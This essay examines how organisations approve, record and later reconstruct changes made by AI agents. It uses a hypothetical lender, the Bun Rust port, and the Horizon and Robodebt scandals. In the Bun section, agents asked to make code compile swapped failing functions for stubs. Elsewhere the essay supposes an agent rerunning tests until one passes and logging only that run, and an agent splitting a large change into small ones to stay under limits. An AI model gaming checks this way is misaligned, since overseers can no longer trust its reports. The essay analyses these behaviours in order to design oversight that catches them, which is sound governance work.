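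Amazon says the reports of new approval requirements are false. It also says that only one of the incidents involved an AI tool, and none involved AI-written code. In that incident, by Amazon's account, an engineer followed bad advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki, and Amazon's systems let the mistake spread further than it should have.

Outsiders can't tell from these accounts whether the sign-off rule existed. If Amazon's version is right, a rule for AI-written code would not have applied, because a person wrote the change. The author would truthfully have answered no if asked whether AI wrote it, but asking what they had relied on would have brought up the wiki. It also seems safer to base the level of approval on the damage a change could do, regardless of who or what wrote it.

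### A million lines and one engineer

The rewrite of Bun is a much larger case. Bun is a set of tools for running and building JavaScript programs, with over 22 million downloads a month. It consisted of 535,496 lines of Zig, a programming language in which programmers must release memory by hand, and mistakes in doing so had caused crashes and leaks. In May 2026 its creator had AI agents translate it into Rust, a language that prevents many of those mistakes. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) is the creator's own account of the work, which took 11 days. Sumner works at Anthropic, which owns Bun and makes the model he used, so he has an interest in the result looking good.

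At the peak, about 64 copies of the model worked at once. One copy wrote each piece of code, and at least two others reviewed it. The reviewers saw only the change, without the writer's reasoning, and had instructions to assume it was wrong. They caught real errors, such as memory the program would have released twice. When Sumner asked the agents to get the code to compile, they replaced some failing functions with stubs, so he told the reviewers to reject workarounds that needed a long justification.

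The final change added 1,009,272 lines. To read them all in the 11 days, Sumner would have had to read 127 lines a minute for 12 hours a day, so his approval could not mean that he had read all the code. He did read "a lot" of it beside the original and checked that the reviewers were catching discrepancies. He also confirmed that Bun's existing tests were running, with none skipped or deleted, and that they passed on all six platforms. On one platform, the tests made nearly 1.4 million checks.

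An honest approval might have read: "I chose the method, sampled the code, and confirmed that the old tests pass. I accept this version for further testing." That approval could not have covered faults that the tests weren't designed to find. Sumner made a similar distinction when he merged the new code into the main version before he was confident enough to release it.

The port introduced 19 known regressions, things that had worked before and then broke, and Sumner says the team has fixed them all. One came from a storage size that, like the lender's 0.92, no person had chosen. An agent had set it to 64 as a placeholder, which cut the number of long filenames Bun could handle from 8.4 million to 270,272, and real projects hit that limit.

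Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, switched to the Rust version of Bun in June, before its general release. Willison (2026) found an unreleased Bun version number in his copy of Claude Code, which supports the claim that Anthropic was using the Rust version but doesn't show how well it worked.

Tests that existed before the port could show whether the new program behaved like the old one, as it was supposed to. The lender's February edit was meant to change the rule's behaviour, so no existing test could show whether the change was wise.

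### Whether approval boards help

DevOps Research and Assessment (DORA), a research programme that studies how software teams work, found little support for sending every AI-written change to a board as a precaution. DORA's *Streamlining change approval* summarises its 2019 finding that approval by outside managers or boards slowed delivery. DORA found no evidence that more formal outside review was associated with fewer failed changes. Slow approval leads teams to save up changes and release them in larger, riskier batches.

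*Accelerate*, a 2018 book by Nicole Forsgren, Jez Humble and Gene Kim, reached the same conclusion. Team Topologies' *When DORA metrics meet governance in banking* quotes it alongside the FCA's figures. The FCA found that boards approved over 90% of the major changes they reviewed, and that some boards rejected none all year. Approval rates may be high because teams fix weak proposals before the meeting, but a board that has never rejected a change will find it hard to show that it checks them.

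DORA's findings are only correlations from surveys, and firms with fragile systems may be more likely to set up boards. Other results support change control in general. *The New Change Management*, by the analyst firm Forrester, reports that effective change management is strongly correlated with system availability, but sending every change to a board is not. In the FCA's sample, firms whose governance arrangements had been in place for more than a year had proportionally fewer incidents from change.

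A bigger problem for the lender is that DORA counts a change as a failure only if it disrupts a service or needs urgent repair. The February edit would count as a success, because nothing crashed and nobody reversed it. He and colleagues' newer figures count changes that developers later reversed, so they would miss the edit too. They also cover reviewers, not approval boards, so DORA's finding still needs to be tested on AI-written changes.

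DORA would reserve boards for trade-offs that need a senior decision. Changing the threshold involves such a trade-off. Any programmer can check in seconds that 0.85 has become 0.92, but deciding who should bear the resulting errors requires someone with authority over the lender's losses. That decision should go to the board, or to the chief risk officer alone, and other checks should cover the code.

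### Approving a class of changes in advance

If people can't examine each change, they can examine a type of change once and set limits for it. Morgan Lewis' *FCA publishes report on implementing technology change* (2021), a law firm's summary of the FCA's review, recommends automating the approval of smaller operational changes. The limits need to be tighter for AI agents than for people, because an agent can make a hundred small changes in an afternoon.

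The lender might let its software-writing agent add abbreviations that the matching rule treats as equal, such as "Bros" and "Brothers". The approval could set these conditions:

- The agent may edit the abbreviation list but not the threshold.
- On 1,000 stored notices with known owners, an edit may not turn any right answer into a wrong one.
- All edits since the class began may together change no more than 20 of the 1,000 results.
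- Separate software, with its own account, runs the tests and releases the edit.

The third condition stops the agent from making a large change in small pieces. If the lender had allowed threshold edits of up to 0.01, the agent could have raised the threshold from 0.85 to 0.92 in seven edits without breaking the limit.

The head of credit modelling would be the named owner of this class and answer for every edit made under it, including those no person saw. The approval would lapse after three months, or sooner if anyone had to reverse an edit. It would also lapse if the agent or its model changed version, because the lender's experience with the old version may not hold for the new one. Once it lapsed, each edit would need its own approval until the owner renewed the approval for the class.

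Automatic tests can serve as evidence in the change record if the record names the tests, their version, who wrote them and the data they used. The record should also include failed runs. Otherwise, the agent could keep trying until something passed and record only that run. The agent must not be able to edit the stored notices. For the matching rule, the test results should show both kinds of error, since "all tests pass" hid one of them.

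Planning a staged release requires estimating how long it will take to collect enough affected cases. About 600 notices a year score between the old and new thresholds, or 2.4 per working day. If the lender had tried the new threshold on a tenth of its applications, it would have taken more than 80 working days to collect 20 such notices. If it had instead run both versions on every application and acted only on the old version's results, it would have collected 20 in just over eight working days. A person checking those 20 could expect to find that three belonged to the applicants.

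Firms also need to rehearse undoing a change. The firms in the FCA's workshops stressed well-tested plans for this, and Knight's removal of good code shows what can happen without one. The lender can restore the old threshold in seconds, but that doesn't correct the files already decided. By 12 March, after ten working days, the new threshold would have dropped about 24 notices that the old one would have kept, and about four of those would have been real debts. To reverse the change fully, the lender has to find those files through the rule's version number and send them to a person.

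### The change record, rewritten

| Field | What the lender kept | What it needed |
|---|---|---|
| Reason | "Please fix" | 41 complaints since December about strangers' debts |
| Category | None | Normal, because no pre-approved class covers the threshold |
| Author | Software-writing agent | The agent's version, the model's release and the instructions in force |
| Options refused | None | Keep 0.85 until a person can check near-matches; hold all near-match applications |
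| Tests | "All tests pass" | Of 200 old notices scoring 0.85 to 0.92, the edit correctly drops 170 and wrongly drops 30 |
| Review | A second agent on the same model | A credit modeller who read the request, the edit and the test results |
| Approval | An engineer's click | Head of credit modelling, by name: "I checked the test results and approve 0.92 until 31 May" |
| Accepted loss | None | The entry that the chief risk officer signed on 25 February |
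| Release | The same agent, at once | A release engineer, on 26 February, after both versions had run side by side |
| Reversal | None | Restore 0.85 and send a person every notice dropped in the meantime; rehearsed on 24 February |

The agent should fill in most of the right-hand column, since it has the test results and the version numbers. People would have to supply the approval and the accepted loss, and probably also the reason, because the complaints team knew things that weren't in its request.

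The bakery might still have got its loan. In three months, the new threshold would have hidden about 23 real debts that the old one would have caught. The chief risk officer would have agreed to that, and the bakery's debt could have been one of them. But a person would have been shown the near-matches from the side-by-side run before the edit took effect, and finding three real tax debts among twenty might have changed somebody's mind.

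## Reconstructing a decision after a complaint or failure

Suppose the bakery stops paying in December, nine months after the lender approved its loan. The lender asks an investigator who had no part in the loan to explain the approval. Before she reads anything, she should stop the software from deleting records related to the file. At Renton, the factory's security video had expired more than two months before the door plug blew out.

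### The bakery's file, in order

She starts with the versions in force on 12 March, because she can't interpret the rest of the log without them. Entry 3466 lists version 7 of the matching rule, version 9 of the sorting instructions and the January release of the supplier's model. If the log didn't record these versions and somebody had since restored the old threshold, she might test the current rule, see it keep the notice and wrongly conclude that the agent had malfunctioned in March.

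Next she gathers the log for the whole application and requests the state tax database's record of the lender's query. If the two agree, she can say with some confidence what the agents fetched. If she has only the lender's log, she can say only what the lender's software recorded. If she has neither, she must rely on the loan agreement, a signature and the officer's memory of a few minutes' work nine months ago.

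She finds the discarded notice through the log. The tax numbers on the notice and the application match, so the debt was the bakery's. If the log entry were missing, she could search the tax database again and might find the arrears. But she could only guess whether the agents had never searched, had searched too early or had found the notice and dropped it. She also couldn't tell whether the officer had seen the notice, which would be hard on the officer because no one else's name is on the loan.

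Version 6 of the rule would have kept the notice, so she turns to the change record of 26 February. It contains the complaints team's request, the agent's twelve tests and the engineer's click. She could have worked out from two saved copies of the rule that 0.85 became 0.92, but not why, since someone who just wanted to approve more loans could have made the same change.

She then looks for a record of who accepted the errors that the new threshold would cause, and finds none. She can report that nobody signed if the lender keeps all acceptances in one numbered register with no gaps, but if they are scattered through managers' email, she may have missed one. A signed entry would have let her compare the number of missed notices that the chief risk officer accepted with the number that occurred.

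Finally, she looks for other customers the change may have affected. The new threshold has been in force for about 200 working days. At 2.4 notices a day, it has dropped about 480 that the old one would have kept, and about 72 of those probably belong to the applicants. She can use the version number to list the 480 notices, and checking them at 15 minutes each takes 120 hours. Without version numbers, she would have to search 80,000 applications.

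A search that begins with a bad loan will miss the people the lender wrongly refused. Over the same 200 days, the rule linked about 736 applicants to strangers' tax notices, just as it had linked the garage to one. Refused applicants have no loans to default on, so she has to search the refusals separately.

Some questions remain open even with a complete record. The log shows why the lender made the loan, but the bakery may have stopped paying for reasons unrelated to its tax. The officer may sincerely say that she would have refused the loan if she had seen the notice, but nobody can test that now.

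### Horizon

The lender's investigator wants to know what happened. At Britain's Post Office, people with access to the best record often didn't look at it.

Subpostmasters run local branches under contract to the Post Office. From 2000 they kept their accounts on Horizon, a computer system that Fujitsu operated. If a branch held less cash than Horizon showed, the subpostmaster had to make up the difference. Between 1999 and 2015, courts reportedly convicted more than 900 subpostmasters of theft, fraud and false accounting on Horizon evidence (*Technology In Disputes*, PLC Magazine, 2025). Parliament quashed the convictions in 2024.

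Fewer than 600 subpostmasters sued the Post Office. Mr Justice Fraser's *Judgment (No.6) "Horizon Issues"* (2019) found that bugs in Horizon had caused false shortfalls many times. It also examined the records in detail and found that they had failed in several ways.

The most reliable record was the audit store, which kept every keystroke made in a branch and was supposed to be unalterable. Fujitsu held it and charged for requests above a yearly allowance. In disputes, the Post Office usually relied instead on a management system called Credence. In October 2012, Credence recorded the subpostmaster at the Lepton branch as having reversed a customer's £76.09 phone bill payment. He paid the Post Office that sum but denied reversing the payment and brought in a forensic accountant. A check of the audit data then showed that he was right. Few people would hire an accountant over £76.09, but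 Fraser observed that the error would not have emerged without one.

Other records didn't exist, so even an honest investigator with full access would have had to guess. Fujitsu's staff could insert, edit or delete transactions in a branch's accounts without the subpostmaster's knowledge, and an insertion could look like the subpostmaster's own work. Fujitsu kept no logs of its most powerful users before 2009, and until July 2015 the logs showed only when those users logged on and off. One powerful role was used 2,175 times between 2009 and 2019, but the experts couldn't establish what most of that use was for.

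Horizon was also deliberately designed without a button for disputing a figure. Subpostmasters had to complete their accounts using Horizon's figures before they could open for the next trading period, so the record made them appear to agree. In an earlier judgment, in March 2019, Fraser rejected the Post Office's argument that these accounts were legally settled.

Where Fujitsu did record faults, the people who needed the records had trouble getting them. A Fujitsu employee wrote of one fault in 2006 that "this problem has been around for years". During the lawsuit, the Post Office first denied that the known error logs existed, then called them irrelevant, and then said they were under Fujitsu's control. This account comes from the Post Office's own summary of the judgment, *Summary of the Horizon Issues Judgment*, held by the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry. The Post Office eventually produced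 218,000 error records two weeks before the experts' documents were due.

The Post Office also failed to act on a critic's claims about Horizon. On 1 July 2016, its chief executive asked for a point-by-point report on the claims, but later that day the manager who had passed on her request told staff to "stand down". The Post Office redacted the reason from the emails, and none of its witnesses explained it.

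The Post Office's expert argued that bugs were very unlikely to have affected the claimants, because Horizon had produced more than three million sets of monthly accounts with few complaints. Fraser gave this argument no weight. A dispute about one branch in one month depends on the evidence about that branch and month. He also refused to accept the better system in use from 2017 as evidence that its predecessors were reliable. The same reasoning applies to the bakery. The matching rule catches 98% of real tax notices, but that figure doesn't show whose notice the agent threw away.

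### The presumption that computers work

Criminal courts in England and Wales presume that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary. Until 2000, whoever relied on a computer's records in a criminal case had to prove that it was working properly. Counsel's *The presumption that computers are reliable* says that in principle it takes little to rebut the presumption. A briefing by experts, *Presumption that computers are reliable*, argues that doing so is often impossible in practice, especially when a large institution runs the system. The Horizon case supports the briefing's argument, since the defendants had little chance of finding a bug that the Post Office and Fujitsu hadn't told them about.

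In January 2025, the British government asked for views on changing the rule. PLC Magazine describes a proposal to keep a presumption for material that a device merely records, such as text messages. Anyone relying on material generated by software, including AI output, might have to prove that the software worked. The lender's log would contain both the recorded time at which an agent opened the notice and the generated conclusion that the notice belonged to another firm.

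The presumption was still in force after August 2025, according to Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age*. Changing it might not have saved the subpostmasters. The Ministry of Justice's *Use of computer evidence in court to be interrogated* blames deliberate failures to examine and disclose evidence, and notes that a new presumption can't stop a party from misleading a court. That is a fair point about the hidden error logs, but a duty to prove that the system worked could have made a difference where Fujitsu never kept logs.

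In July 2025, a public inquiry published the first volume of its report, which covers the harm to victims and their compensation. It concluded that the Post Office's leaders should have realised that the Horizon system was unreliable, but kept up "the fiction that its data was always accurate", according to *Post Office bosses 'maintained fiction' Horizon was accurate, inquiry concludes* (Payne, 2025). A year later, the inquiry's chair was still working on the rest of the report, according to *Progress Update from Sir Wyn Williams* (Williams, 2026). The police are waiting for the full report before they recommend charges, according to *Post Office Inquiry final report delayed yet again* (Post Office Scandal).

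### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme was a 2015 budget measure to recover supposed overpayments from people on welfare, going back to 2010–11. Government lawyers had put the main objection in writing before the scheme began. In 2023, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme found that the scheme's method, income averaging, was neither accurate nor lawful as used.

Suppose a woman earned $26,000 in the first half of a year, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the second half. Averaging spreads her pay evenly over 26 fortnights, at $1,000 each, so she appears to have earned $13,000 while on benefits, although she earned nothing in that time. The calculation fills a gap in the government's records with a guess, and she might need payslips from years earlier to disprove it.

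The Department of Human Services designed the scheme, and its June 2014 minute did not identify the law as an obstacle. That November, lawyers advised the Department of Social Services that averaging "did not accord with legislation". The commission found no evidence that anyone passed this advice to Human Services at the time, according to LSJ, an Australian legal magazine.

An investigator therefore needs to know who received the advice as well as what it said. An official who never saw it needed better information, but one who read it and continued anyway should answer for that choice. The commissioner, Catherine Holmes, found plenty of this deliberate conduct. In her preface, which the Tasmanian Times reprinted in *Report* (2023), she describes "dishonesty and collusion" to hide the scheme's lack of legal foundation.

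Tribunals also rejected averaging in numerous individual cases, yet the scheme continued until 2019, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*. These cases reconstructed individual decisions, but the government did not apply what they showed to other people's debts. Only in 2020 did it decide to reduce every debt based on averaging to zero, as APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commision* (2024) records. A lender that corrected the garage's file but left the other 735 unchanged would make the same mistake.

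### A reconstruction drill

The lender can look for gaps in its records before a loss occurs. Each quarter, software could pick 30 past decisions at random and give them to a reviewer who took no part in them. The reviewer would have four hours per file to answer the questions from the bakery's case, including which versions were in force and which other customers were affected. She could use the records but not interview anyone, because after a real failure the people involved may have left.

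The reviewer should count a file as explained only if a recorded entry supports each of her answers, because a capable person can write a convincing explanation even when the record has gaps. A second reviewer could work through five of the same files separately. If their accounts differ, at least one of them has misread something or guessed.

These results are invented:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
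| Files fully explained | 21 of 30 |
| Median time per file | 2.5 hours |
| Files where nobody had accepted the rule's errors | 5 |
| Files with no copy of a document that the agent read | 3 |
| Files with no version number for the instructions | 1 |

The measured share is 70%, but with only 30 files the true share could be from about 51% to 85%, so a rise to 75% next quarter would be little evidence of improvement. The list of missing entries is more useful, because five of the nine failures have the same cause and one new form might fix them.

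Recent decisions are the easiest to explain, so half the sampled files should be more than a year old. By then, documents may have expired and the supplier may have withdrawn the model. The lender could also add a few files from the weeks after a rule change.

Fujitsu might have done well in a drill like this on a case like Lepton's because its staff could read the audit store, but the subpostmaster couldn't. The lender should therefore repeat the drill on some files with only the papers an applicant would receive. If the share of decisions explained drops from 70% to 10%, applicants have little chance of showing that the lender is wrong.

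### Who holds the record and who may see it

The head of small-business lending is a poor choice to hold the record of her own workflow, because it may show that she was at fault. Internal audit could hold it instead, or an outside keeper could for the most serious decisions. That keeper should not be the company that runs the agents. The Post Office, for example, depended on Fujitsu both to run Horizon and to find out whether Horizon was wrong.

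| Who | What they should see | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Workflow's owner | Every entry for her workflow | She can't edit or delete entries, and the software logs what she opens |
| Internal auditor | Everything, including the owner's searches | She doesn't need the owner's permission, and reports to the board |
| Regulator | Any file it asks for, and an index of the records that exist | The lender doesn't choose the files |
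| Affected person | What the lender used or set aside about them, and why | The lender removes other people's private details |

The index matters because people can't ask for a record they don't know exists. Even a precise request can fail if the other side decides what is relevant. In July 2018, the subpostmasters' expert asked for certain records of changes to Horizon. The Post Office's solicitors called them irrelevant, but the Post Office's expert later based a whole report on them.

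Lenders have reasons to withhold some details from applicants. Someone who knew that the rule requires a name-match score of 0.92 could alter a trading name enough to score below it. The tax notice in the garage's file also contains private information about a stranger. But the garage's owner doesn't need the threshold or the stranger's address. Whatever minimum explanation the law requires, he needs to know that the lender found a $22,000 tax notice and matched the names without comparing tax numbers. If he also had the last few digits of the tax number on the notice, he could clear up the mistake in one phone call.

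The applicant also needs time to check the record and a format he can use. Subpostmasters could see their own transaction logs for only 42 days, later 60, and could print them on a till roll, which for one day in a busy branch would have been as long as a courtroom. The lender should give applicants a readable copy for as long as they can complain. It should also add any reply to the same file, dated and in the applicant's own words, so that the next person to open the file sees that the debt is disputed.
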